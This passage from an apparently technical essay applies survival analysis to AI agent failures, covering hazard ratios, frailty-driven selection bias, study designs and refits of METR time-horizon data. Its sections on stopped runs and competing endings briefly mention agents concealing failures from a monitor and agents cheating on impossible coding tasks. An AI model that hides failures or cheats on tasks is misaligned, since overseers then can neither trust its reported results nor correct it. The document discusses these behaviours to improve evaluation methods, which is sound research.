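| Accelerated failure time model | The factor speeds up or slows down time to failure by a constant multiple | That multiple |
| Restricted mean survival time | Nothing about the shape of the hazards | Average failure-free steps up to a fixed cutoff |

In the first model, β₁ is the log hazard ratio at t = 1, and each doubling of time multiplies the hazard ratio by 2 to the power β₂. Owen and Abrams used this model for the chemotherapy trials and estimated β₂ at 0.09 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.193), so the estimated ratio rose by about 6% with each doubling of follow-up time.

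In a study of 979 women with breast cancer, Bellera and colleagues modeled a changing effect as a function of time instead of its logarithm. An ordinary Cox model showed no significant effect of hormone-receptor status on the risk of metastases. When the hazard ratio was allowed to change, women whose tumors lacked hormone receptors had 1.8 times the hazard of other women one year after surgery, 1.3 times at three years and the same hazard at five, after which the estimated effect reversed.

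The choice between t and log t matters little within the observed period but a great deal beyond it. Suppose the ratio in a test is 3.0 at step 10 and 2.4 at step 50. A straight line in log t through these points predicts a ratio of 1.7 at step 500, while a straight line in t predicts 0.2, which would mean that the faulty tool strongly protects against failure. Fifty steps of data are not enough to tell which line is right. Medical researchers also extrapolate in this way. Owen and Abrams, comparing melanoma treatments, extrapolated nine of 13 trials past their observed periods, by two years on average.

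*Piecewise ratios* rely less on an assumed formula for how the effect changes. The analyst divides the run into intervals and, in each one, compares the failures per step of exposed and unexposed runs. In work that Dickman reproduces, Putter and colleagues give the approximate variance of the log ratio as 1/d₁ + 1/d₀, where d₁ and d₀ are the numbers of exposed and unexposed failures. Thirty exposed and ten unexposed failures over the same number of steps give a ratio of 3, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.1. The analyst should set the boundaries before looking at the data, because anyone who searches for a striking split will usually find one.

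*Landmark analysis* measures time to failure from a chosen step. The analyst keeps only the runs still going at, say, step 200, records each run's factor level at that step, and compares later failures. Recording the level at the landmark avoids a common mistake. If an analyst labels a run "compacted" because the agent compressed its context at step 300, that run must have survived its first 300 steps, so compaction will look protective.

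*Discrete-time logistic regression* suits agents well because their steps are already discrete. Each step of each run becomes one row of data, and the model is

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx + γ x g(t).

The term αₜ is the baseline at step t, and γ measures how the factor's effect changes with g(t). Bogdanov and colleagues used a model like this, without the γ term, for the marshmallow experiment. Time-varying factors such as context length are easy to include because each row can hold the current value. But if context grows at the same rate in every run, step number and context length carry the same information, and no regression can separate a changing effect from a changing level. The developer needs runs with different context lengths at the same step.

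*Aalen's additive model* writes the hazard as α₀(t) + α₁(t)x and lets both functions vary freely over time. Analysts use it to estimate the running total of α₁, whose slope at any step is the extra risk at that step. For the tool that stops doing harm, the total would climb to 0.10 by step 50 and then stay flat. However, the slope will steepen when the baseline hazard rises, even if the hazard ratio stays constant. The model can also produce impossible negative hazards for strongly protective factors.

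An *accelerated failure time model* assumes that exposed runs go through the same course as unexposed runs, only faster. If exposure speeds up time by a factor a, then S₁(t) = S₀(at). In the Weibull model, S₀(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ), so the exposed curve is exp(−aᵏ(λt)ᵏ) and the hazard ratio is aᵏ at every step. Only the Weibull family, which includes the constant-hazard model, has both a constant acceleration factor and a constant hazard ratio. In the log-logistic model, S₀(t) = 1 / (1 + (λt)ᵏ), and the hazard ratio starts at aᵏ and moves toward 1. With a = 3 and k = 1, it falls from 3 to 1.5 by the time half of the unexposed runs have failed. A constant acceleration factor in a log-logistic model therefore implies that the exposure's effect on the hazard fades over time.

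*Restricted mean survival time* is the area under the survival curve up to a fixed cutoff. In the running example, unexposed runs average 393 failure-free steps out of 500. Exposed runs average 258 if the ratio stays at 3, but 358 if the tool's effect ends at step 50. These figures are easy to explain and need no assumption about hazards, but they don't show when the harm occurred or what happens after the cutoff.

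### A case from software: how long lines of code last

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) traced 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects and fitted survival models to a sample of about 350,000. The event was removal, which occurred when someone deleted the line with its file or in a large edit. The study covers lines of code rather than agent runs, but it shows that a single ratio can be badly misleading and that data errors can create a trend.

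Declarations, the lines that introduce names such as variables, had an overall hazard ratio of 0.831 compared with control-flow lines such as loops and conditions, which was not statistically significant. Gurov then fitted separate models for the first 90 days of a line's life, for 90 days to a year, and for beyond a year. In the first 90 days the ratio was 0.487, so developers removed declarations at about half the rate of control-flow lines. After that there was no difference. Expression statements showed no difference in the first 90 days, but had a ratio of 1.817 between 90 days and a year, compared with 1.262 overall.

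The Schoenfeld test rejected proportional hazards for 14 of the 15 features, partly because of the mix of projects. Some projects delete code faster than others, so older lines come disproportionately from projects that delete it slowly. When Gurov gave every project its own baseline hazard, the test still rejected proportional hazards for ten features.

A data error had also reversed one trend. Developers often rewrite a line, and the original version then no longer exists and can't be removed, but Gurov's software had kept such lines in the risk set for another 1,081 days on average. With the error, having more tokens in a line seemed to become more protective with age, from a ratio of 0.755 in the first 90 days to 0.691 after a year. After correction, the protective effect weakened with age, from 0.789 to 0.896. An analyst would make the same mistake with agent data by leaving a run in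 the risk set after it has finished its task. Any factor that helps agents finish sooner would then appear more and more protective as the run goes on.

Gurov had also treated lines of code as independent, although developers add and delete them in batches. Allowing for correlation within projects made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. Gurov's earlier preprint, *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), presented lines inside conditional branches as the clearest example of a changing effect. Gurov has since withdrawn that claim because the effect is not significant with the wider intervals. Repeated runs of an agent on the same task are likely to be similarly correlated, so evaluators should compute confidence intervals that allow for correlation within tasks.

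### How many failures it takes

Detecting a change in an effect takes far more data than detecting the effect. Suppose that a test has d failures, split about evenly between exposed and unexposed runs. By the variance formula for piecewise ratios, the log hazard ratio has a variance of 2/d + 2/d = 4/d. An 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 2 at the 5% level requires

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log 2)² ≈ 65 failures.

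To detect a fall from 2 to 1, the developer has to compare estimates from the two halves of the run. If each half contains half of the failures, each estimate has a variance of 8/d, and their difference has a variance of 16/d. The developer therefore needs four times as many failures, about 260. If 7% of runs fail during the test, that means about 3,700 runs instead of 930.

Fewer failures are needed when the two halves are equally informative. If only a tenth of the failures happen in the later period, the number needed rises to about 730. Detecting a smaller change, from 3 to 2, would take about 760 failures even with equal halves.

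Showing that an effect is constant is harder still, because the developer must rule out changes large enough to matter. Suppose a safety argument still holds if the late hazard ratio differs from the early one by a factor of up to 1.5. An equivalence test checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within those limits. It needs about 830 failures to have an 80% chance of success when the effect is constant. Passing this test is much stronger evidence of constancy than a non-significant Schoenfeld test, and the developer must state in advance how much change would be acceptable.

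### Whether to test at all

Stensrud and Hernán argue that "statistical tests for proportional hazards are unnecessary". They expect hazards in medicine not to be proportional because treatment effects change over time and because some people are more susceptible to disease than others, so those who remain at risk differ more and more from those who started. Since the hazard ratio almost certainly varies, a high p-value probably means that the study was too small to detect the variation. They recommend treating the Cox estimate as a weighted average and reporting survival differences or restricted mean survival times alongside it. In later correspondence with Dickman, they asked why anyone would make an assumption that is neither reasonable nor needed, and suggested logistic regression and time-varying hazard ratios instead.

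Sjölander and Dickman (2024), in *Why test for proportional hazards—or any other model assumptions?*, accept that testing for exact proportionality is pointless, but say this is true of every statistical assumption, because a large enough sample will reject any of them. They argue that analysts still have to check whether hazards are close enough to proportional for the purpose at hand. They also doubt that varying susceptibility rules out near-proportionality. If a treatment's effect grows from an 80% to a 90% increase in risk while the most susceptible patients drop out, the two changes can cancel and leave the measured ratio at 1.8. Dickman worries that, in practice, readers may take "tests are unnecessary" to mean that a single ratio is enough.

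The statistician David Freedman was more skeptical of the model itself. In *Survival Analysis*, he argues that randomizing patients does nothing to justify the assumption of proportional hazards and that analysts should start with simpler methods such as survival curves.

In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) respond to an earlier critique by Hernán and defend hazard ratios, provided that analysts let them vary over time. They point out that changes in a ratio often have a plausible medical cause. In one study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients, a kidney transplant multiplied the death rate by 2.8 in the first weeks and by 0.3 after a year or more. An average would hide both the danger of the operation and the benefit of the new kidney.

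Stensrud and Hernán are right that a non-significant test for proportional hazards is poor evidence that a risk factor's effect stays constant over a long AI deployment. However, the survival differences they prefer are no better than a hazard ratio for extrapolating from step 50 to step 500. A developer who has to predict later failures needs to know how the effect changes, and so should report the hazard ratio separately for different stretches of the run, with confidence intervals wide enough to reflect the number of failures in each.

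### Introducing the factor at random steps

Most experiments set the factor at the start, giving some runs a faulty tool and others a working one. This makes the two groups comparable at step 1 but not at step 400, because by then some of the more fragile runs with the faulty tool have failed. In the simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, a hidden susceptibility that randomization had balanced at the start became unbalanced between the groups in later years, even though the treatment's effect never changed.

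A more direct design is to randomize runs at the step of interest. Every run starts with the working tool. At step 400, the developer randomly selects half of the remaining runs, switches them to the faulty tool for ten steps, and compares failures between the two halves during those steps. The developer does the same with other runs at step 10 or step 100. The groups in each comparison were alike when the exposure began, and the exposure always lasts ten steps, so the developer can plot the hazard ratio against the step at which the exposure started. Researchers in mobile health use a related design, the micro-randomized trial, in which an app repeatedly randomizes whether to send its user a prompt.

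Some selection remains, because with a baseline hazard of 0.001 per step, a third of runs will have failed by step 400 for reasons other than the factor. The hazard ratio at that step therefore describes only the runs that survived to it, but the factor has not yet affected which runs survive.

The design needs many runs. With 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed runs at each starting step, hazards of 0.003 and 0.001 per step would produce about 30 and 10 failures in ten steps. If the hazard ratio fell from 3 at step 10 to 1 at step 400, the developer would detect the fall slightly less than half the time. Unlike a medical researcher, a developer can save the complete state of a run at step 400, including its files and any outside systems it uses, and continue from it many times with and without the factor. The two groups then share the same history, and nobody has to repeat the first 400 steps.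 But continuations of one saved state are not independent, so the experiment still needs many different saved states.

Exposing a run for ten steps measures only the effect of a fresh fault. A tool that has been faulty since step 1 may have filled the agent's notes with errors. To study long exposure, the developer can expose some runs from the start and randomly repair the tool in half of those that reach step 400. The hazard ratio between unrepaired and repaired runs then measures the effect of continued exposure. If most of the damage is already in the notes, repairing the tool will make little difference and the ratio will be close to 1, even though the faulty tool has done lasting harm.

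## How selection can make a constant effect appear to change

Runs on hard tasks end early, so the runs still going at step 400 are mostly on easier tasks and no longer represent all the runs that started. A harmful factor speeds this up, so the exposed group loses its hard tasks sooner than the unexposed group. The hazard ratio between the groups can then change even if the factor's effect on each task stays the same.

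### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 10% per step, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 1%. The pooled hazard at step 1 is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 12% of the runs on hard tasks are still going, compared with 82% of the runs on easy ones. Hard tasks now make up only 13% of the surviving runs, so the pooled hazard at step 21 is 2.2%. The agent appears to get safer as it works, even though the hazard of each task stays the same.

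In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explained falling reoffending rates among released prisoners in the same way. If the group includes both "reformed" and "incorrigible" people, its overall rate can fall over time even though each person's risk is constant. The same effect may explain the falling hazards that analysts have inferred from AI agents' benchmark results.

Now add a faulty tool that triples the hazard of every task at every step, to 0.30 and 0.03.

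| Step | Pooled hazard, unexposed | Pooled hazard, exposed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| 13 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 1.1 |
| 21 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.4 |
| 51 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8 |

By step 13, hard tasks make up 24% of the unexposed survivors but only 2% of the exposed ones, so the tool's harm barely shows in the pooled hazard ratio. The ratio then climbs back toward 3 as the unexposed group loses its hard tasks too. A developer who tested for 13 steps would conclude that the effect was fading, while one who watched from step 13 to step 51 would conclude that it was growing. Dumas and Stensrud point out that a pooled hazard ratio can lie outside the range of the ratios in its subgroups.

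### The shrinking-ratio formula

*Frailty* is an unobserved multiplier on the hazard, such as a task's hidden difficulty. Suppose a task with frailty Z has hazard Z × h₀(t) without the risk factor and r × Z × h₀(t) with it, where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard of a task of average difficulty. The true hazard ratio is then r for every task at every step. In continuous time, a run without the factor survives to time t with probability exp(−ZH₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the running total of h₀ up to time t.

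If Z follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, averaging over tasks gives an unexposed survival curve of (1 + θH₀)^(−1/θ). The average frailty of the survivors is 1/(1 + θH₀), which falls as H₀ grows. Exposed runs accumulate hazard r times as fast, so the average frailty of their survivors is 1/(1 + θrH₀). Each group's hazard is its average frailty times h₀, with an extra factor of r for the exposed group, and dividing one by the other gives

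observed ratio = r(1 + θH₀) / (1 + θrH₀).

With r = 3 and θ = 1, the ratio halves by the time half of the unexposed runs have failed:

| H₀ | Unexposed runs failed | Exposed runs failed | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 13% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 91% | 97% | 1.1 |

At a baseline hazard of 0.001 per step, H₀ reaches 0.05 at step 50 and 0.5 at step 500. A variance of 1 means the hardest tenth of tasks have at least 2.3 times the average hazard. The formula also applies to safeguards. A safeguard that always cuts the hazard to a third appears to cut it only to half by H₀ = 1.

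The long-run limit of the observed hazard ratio depends on the shape of the frailty distribution, which nobody observes. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* gives examples in which the true ratio is r and the observed ratio tends to 1 for gamma frailty, √r for inverse Gaussian frailty, and 1/√r for compound Poisson frailty, under which some subjects can never fail. In the compound Poisson example, a factor that triples every hazard would eventually appear protective, with an observed ratio of 0.58.

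Selection can also make an effect appear to grow stronger when the effect differs between tasks. Vaupel and Yashin describe a treatment that works for only some members of a population. The others die sooner, so the treated group increasingly consists of people the treatment helps, and the treatment appears to become more effective. If a safeguard cuts the hazard from 0.003 to 0.001 on half of all tasks and does nothing on the rest, the pooled hazard ratio starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.51 after 500 steps, even though the safeguard's effect on each task stays the same.

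A safeguard that works only at first can even appear to raise the hazard later. If it halves every hazard in the easy-and-hard mixture for the first 20 steps and then stops working, the pooled hazard at step 21 is 3.6% for the protected runs and 2.2% for the others. The protected runs have a higher hazard only because more of them are hard tasks that would have failed already without the safeguard. In Vaupel and Yashin's version, pediatricians save frail children, some of whom die later, so doctors who treat the old appear to be getting worse results.

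### How large the distortion is

Hernán (2010), in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, brought this problem to a wide medical audience with a trial of hormone therapy in postmenopausal women. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that such a decline need not mean that the therapy became protective, because the women most susceptible to heart disease would have developed it earlier if they took hormones.

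Abrahamowicz and colleagues accepted the mechanism but doubted that it could explain a decline this large. They simulated trials of the same size, about 16,600 women with 335 cases of heart disease, in which the true ratio was always 1.81. Even when a hidden trait multiplied a woman's risk by 25, none of 6,000 simulated trials gave a ratio as low as 0.70 in the last period. They also noted that the 95% interval around the observed ratio of 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, and that a review of 27 large trials had found no systematic fading of hazard ratios.

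A better explanation for part of the decline is that 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. Stopping changed the factor's level, and an AI agent that learns to avoid a faulty tool would produce the same pattern. This can't explain the whole decline, because the ratio for women who kept to the treatment was 1.50 over the whole trial, well below 1.81.

The dispute is partly about which frailty distributions are plausible. *The built-in selection bias* reports that Stensrud and colleagues reproduced the decline with compound Poisson frailty. Abrahamowicz and colleagues consider the assumptions behind that simulation clinically implausible. They also argue that unmeasured susceptibility can't explain a benefit that increases late in a trial. That argument holds for the steady decay they have in mind, but not for a treatment that works for only some patients, as Vaupel and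 Yashin's example shows.

Selection matters less when failures are rare. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated the effect of a hidden trait that raised the risk tenfold. When fewer than 15% of participants had events, the trait made a true ratio of 2 look like about 1.8 at worst. When 57% of participants had events and half carried the trait, the ratio looked like about 1.2 by the eighth year.

Long agent runs can easily be closer to the second case. In the running example, 78% of exposed runs fail by step 500. Tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. The reassuring medical results therefore don't apply to agents that fail often, though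 they may apply to rare, severe failures.

### Immortal time

Some factors can reach a high level only in runs that survive long enough. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and receives a useless reminder of its rules after every tenth step. After a 100-step test, an analyst groups the runs by how many reminders they received in total. Every run with fewer than five reminders failed, while only 39% of those with five or more did. The reminders appear strongly protective only because a run had to survive 50 steps to receive the fifth one.

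Epidemiologists call those 50 steps *immortal time* because members of the high-reminder group, by definition, cannot fail during them. Any method that uses only what was known at each step, such as landmark analysis, avoids the problem.

Even then, a cumulative factor can look protective. A run that has received a lot of some harmful input without failing is probably one of the sturdier ones, and its low hazard may reflect that sturdiness. Li and colleagues' finding that accumulated drift in users' prompts seemed to protect chatbots needs to be checked for both problems.

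### Stopped runs and handovers

A human supervisor who stops or takes over runs that look dangerous also changes which runs remain. In the running example, suppose a supervisor starts watching at step 51. Garbled tool output is easy to spot, so the supervisor stops two-thirds of the exposed runs that are about to fail, but none of the unexposed ones. The recorded hazard of exposed runs drops from 0.003 to 0.001, and the hazard ratio drops from 3 to 1. If the supervisor caught the same share in both groups, both hazards would fall and the ratio would stay at 3. The ratio is misleading only when interventions depend on the factor or on something related to it.

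Treating the stopped runs as censored doesn't solve this, because such stops violate Cox's assumption about censoring. Bouke counts a stop by a monitor as a separate outcome. In a sandbox, where failures do no harm, a developer can also let a random sample of flagged runs continue to estimate how many would have failed.

A monitor that only watches removes no runs, but it can miss failures that an agent conceals. If agents get better at concealment as a run goes on, the recorded hazard will fall even though the true hazard does not.

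### Competing endings

Most runs end because the agent finishes the task, which rules out a later failure. A factor can therefore change how many runs fail without changing the failure hazard. Suppose the failure hazard is 0.001 per step with or without a slow tool, but the tool lowers the hazard of finishing from 0.009 to 0.004. By step 50, 4.4% of runs with the tool have failed, compared with 3.9% of runs without it. By step 500, 18.4% and 9.9% have failed. The relative risk grows from 1.1 to 1.8, although the hazard ratio for failure is 1 throughout, because runs with the tool take longer to finish and so are exposed to the same failure hazard for more steps.

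Completion also changes which tasks remain in the sample. It tends to remove easy tasks, while failure removes hard ones, so the remaining tasks may get harder or easier on balance. Vaupel and Yashin show that reducing one cause of death can change the observed rate of another, even if the two are independent for each person. Similarly, after a developer fixes a bug that used to crash fragile runs, other failures may become more common late in a run.

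Stopping safely is another competing ending. Bouke describes a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which letting agents abort lowered the rate of cheating from 54% to 9%. Because the benchmark did not record aborts as a separate outcome, evaluators can't tell how much of the drop came from agents aborting before they would have cheated. To find out, they would need to log every ending and the step where it occurred, and report the hazard of each type of ending.

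### Designs that separate selection from real change

If each task is run only once, a fading effect and a constant effect with frailty can fit the data equally well, as *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* explains. A more elaborate model doesn't solve this problem. *No cure for cure models* notes that analysts can identify frailty from such data if they assume proportional hazards for each subject, but the developer wants to test that assumption.

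By running each task many times with and without the factor, an analyst can compare exposed and unexposed runs of the same task. In the easy-and-hard mixture, this comparison gives a ratio of 3 at every step for both kinds of task. A Cox model can make the same comparison if each task has its own baseline hazard, an approach Gurov used for software projects. However, fewer than one in a thousand exposed runs on hard tasks get through 20 steps, so nearly all the late evidence comes from easy tasks. Selection can also occur within a task if its runs differ, for instance because some begin with a good plan and others with a bad one.

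Repeated runs can also show whether a falling pooled hazard reflects falling hazards within tasks, through a check that Zhao describes. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of the same task both get through 10 steps as often as a single run gets through 20. In the mixture, both probabilities are 47%. If hazards fell within tasks, the single run would succeed more often than the pair. The check assumes that runs of the same task are independent.

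If the factor is introduced at a randomly chosen step, as described at the end of the previous section, it can't have affected which runs survived to that step. Under the gamma model, the ratio right after exposure is then r, however large H₀ has become. If the ratio is lower when the factor is introduced at step 400 than at step 10, either the effect has changed or the surviving tasks are ones on which the tool matters less. Comparing runs of the same task can tell these apart.

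In a third design, the developer restores the tasks that selection removed by starting every task at step 400 from a state verified as correct, including tasks the agent would usually have failed by then. Zhao did this on a smaller scale with a language model working through 48 linked arithmetic steps. When the model began at step 25 from the correct intermediate value, its error rate was about the same as on the first 24 steps of a 24-step task.

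But the restart also removed the model's own earlier reasoning and shortened the lists of numbers it had to search, and Zhao could not separate these effects. A clean restart gives a fair sample of tasks in an unrealistically tidy context, while continuing from a saved state keeps the real context but only covers runs that survived, so a developer who has the resources for both methods should use them together.

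### When the apparent effect is the right one

For some decisions, the observed ratio is the right one to use, even though selection has altered it. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, argue that in a randomized trial this ratio has a causal meaning for the population, though it doesn't describe any individual. The ratio compares the failure rate among survivors if everyone had received the treatment with the rate among survivors if nobody had. In their example, a treatment halves every patient's hazard, but the pooled ratio drifts from 0.5 toward 1 and then back, and both movements describe what would happen in such a population.

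A company that launches a thousand agents on a mix of tasks will lose them in the same way. In the gamma example, half of the unexposed runs have failed by H₀ = 1. Applying a constant ratio of 3 to their survival curve predicts that 87.5% of exposed runs will have failed, but the true figure is 75%. The company can get the right figure by using the shrinking ratio, without knowing whether selection or a real change caused it to shrink.

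The ratio measured in a test predicts failures in deployment only if the deployment selects runs as the test did. An operator who retries failed tasks keeps sending the hard ones back into the fleet. The timing of exposure also matters. Suppose the fleet works without the faulty tool until the cumulative baseline hazard, H₀, reaches 1, and an update then gives the tool to every remaining agent. The hazard triples at once, because exposure to the tool has not yet removed any of the fragile runs. An operator who relied on the test's ratio of 1.5 at that point would expect half the actual failure rate.

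## Failure curves fitted to benchmark results

The evaluation organization METR rates AI agents by their *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Several analysts have treated METR's results as survival data and asked whether an agent's hazard stays flat, falls or rises as a task goes on. The answer would describe the baseline hazard, so it would not show whether a risk factor's effect changes. Comparisons between stronger and weaker models are an exception, because the choice of model is the risk factor.

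### How METR measures time horizons

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while being timed, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic check scored every run as a success or a failure.

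METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. Written as a survival curve, it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length in human minutes, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. This is the log-logistic model from the section on statistical methods. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), so a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.8 to 1.

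METR released the individual results as Time Horizon 1.0, and later those from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks as Time Horizon 1.1. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented a newer round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). This round adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The main hazard analyses all use the two earlier releases.

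An analyst can read these results as survival data by treating each run on a task of length t as one that either survives t human minutes or doesn't. But METR scores each run only at the end, so the data do not show when a failed run went wrong. Some failures have no obvious moment when this happened. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model and found that the agent had given up too early in 16 of them. In addition, human minutes measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent has been working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

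### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every human minute of a task. The success rate then halves with each additional h minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

In Ord's exponential model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The exponential curve appeared to fit about as well as METR's logistic curve with one fewer parameter, although Ord had not yet compared them formally.

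Human performance did not fit the constant-hazard model. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that a group of people with different constant hazards would produce the same pattern, and added in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could affect the curves for AI agents in the same way.

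Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model, and below 1 it falls with time. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models, with every model tested below 1. Hamilton concluded that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse", and that a run that has survived for a while becomes less likely to fail. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

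The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point. Suppose three agents each have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 1.7 minutes | 39 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 20% |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.8 | 23 seconds | 21 minutes | 25% |

If the constant-hazard model is wrong in the way Hamilton thought, it overestimates agents' reliability on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The last two curves are nearly the same at 80% but differ almost fourfold at 99%. Ord reports a twentyfold gap at 99% with the curves Hamilton actually fitted.

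The data can't show which of these curves is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. In a March research note, METR (2026) tried about a dozen methods and found that the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted held-out tasks about equally well. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks.

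### Why the curve fits both falling and rising hazards

Hamilton and Ord inferred falling hazards within a task from a curve that pools many tasks. A pooled hazard can fall even if every task's hazard is constant, as in the previous section's mixture of easy and hard tasks, and a Weibull fit then gives a κ below 1. Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with b of 1 or less is exactly such a mixture of constant hazards. Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard in every task and large differences in difficulty between tasks. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading models.

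The general result assumes that a task of length t ends in success with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's frailty (the unobserved difficulty multiplier from the previous section) and k is the shape within a task. It also assumes that frailty has the same distribution at every length. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope b can arise from any k that is at least b, but not from a smaller k. The same holds for a Weibull curve with κ in place of b. A smaller k is ruled out because differences in difficulty can flatten a curve but not steepen it.

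An estimate of κ = 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and a larger sample of tasks with one run each would not rule out any of these. The curve shows the direction only if b is above 1, in which case the hazard must rise. In a log-logistic curve, b is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

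Tasks of the same length seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that part of the variation in difficulty probably reflects errors in the tasks' estimated lengths. But Kwa and colleagues also report that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models.

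A few failures on very short tasks can also lower the slope b. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when an agent fails some of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change only added successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. That corresponds to b rising from about 0.6 to about 0.9, even though the agent's results on longer tasks were unchanged.

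Human working time also doesn't track difficulty for AI agents evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that average difficulty for agents hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with length among shorter and longer tasks. This is probably because METR's 20-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for agents as its three-minute ones. Reading the result as a survival curve would instead mean that agents almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. The relationship between working time and difficulty also differs between fields. In a January note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

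### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent several times on each task, and the agreement between those runs contains information about k that the pooled curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent, they both succeed with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k).

This is the same as the chance that a single run succeeds on a task with equal frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks preserves the relation, whatever the distribution of Z. So if S₂(t) is the probability that two runs both succeed,

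S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

With a constant hazard, two runs of the same length are as likely to both succeed as a single run twice as long. If the Weibull shape parameter k is 2, the equivalent single run is only about 1.4 times as long.

At the 50% horizon of a log-logistic curve with b = 0.8, one run succeeds half the time, and two runs both succeed with probability 0.33 if k = 0.8, 0.36 if k = 1 and 0.43 if k = 2. The differences are small, so estimating k takes a lot of data. METR's page gives a rough example for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If runs on the mixed tasks succeeded about half the time, two runs would both succeed about 40% of the time, which is between the values for k = 1 and k = 2.

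Zhao applied this method to both of METR's earlier data releases, which share 155 tasks. The table counts the frontier models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, for which the whole 95% interval for k was above 1:

| Runs or tasks included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
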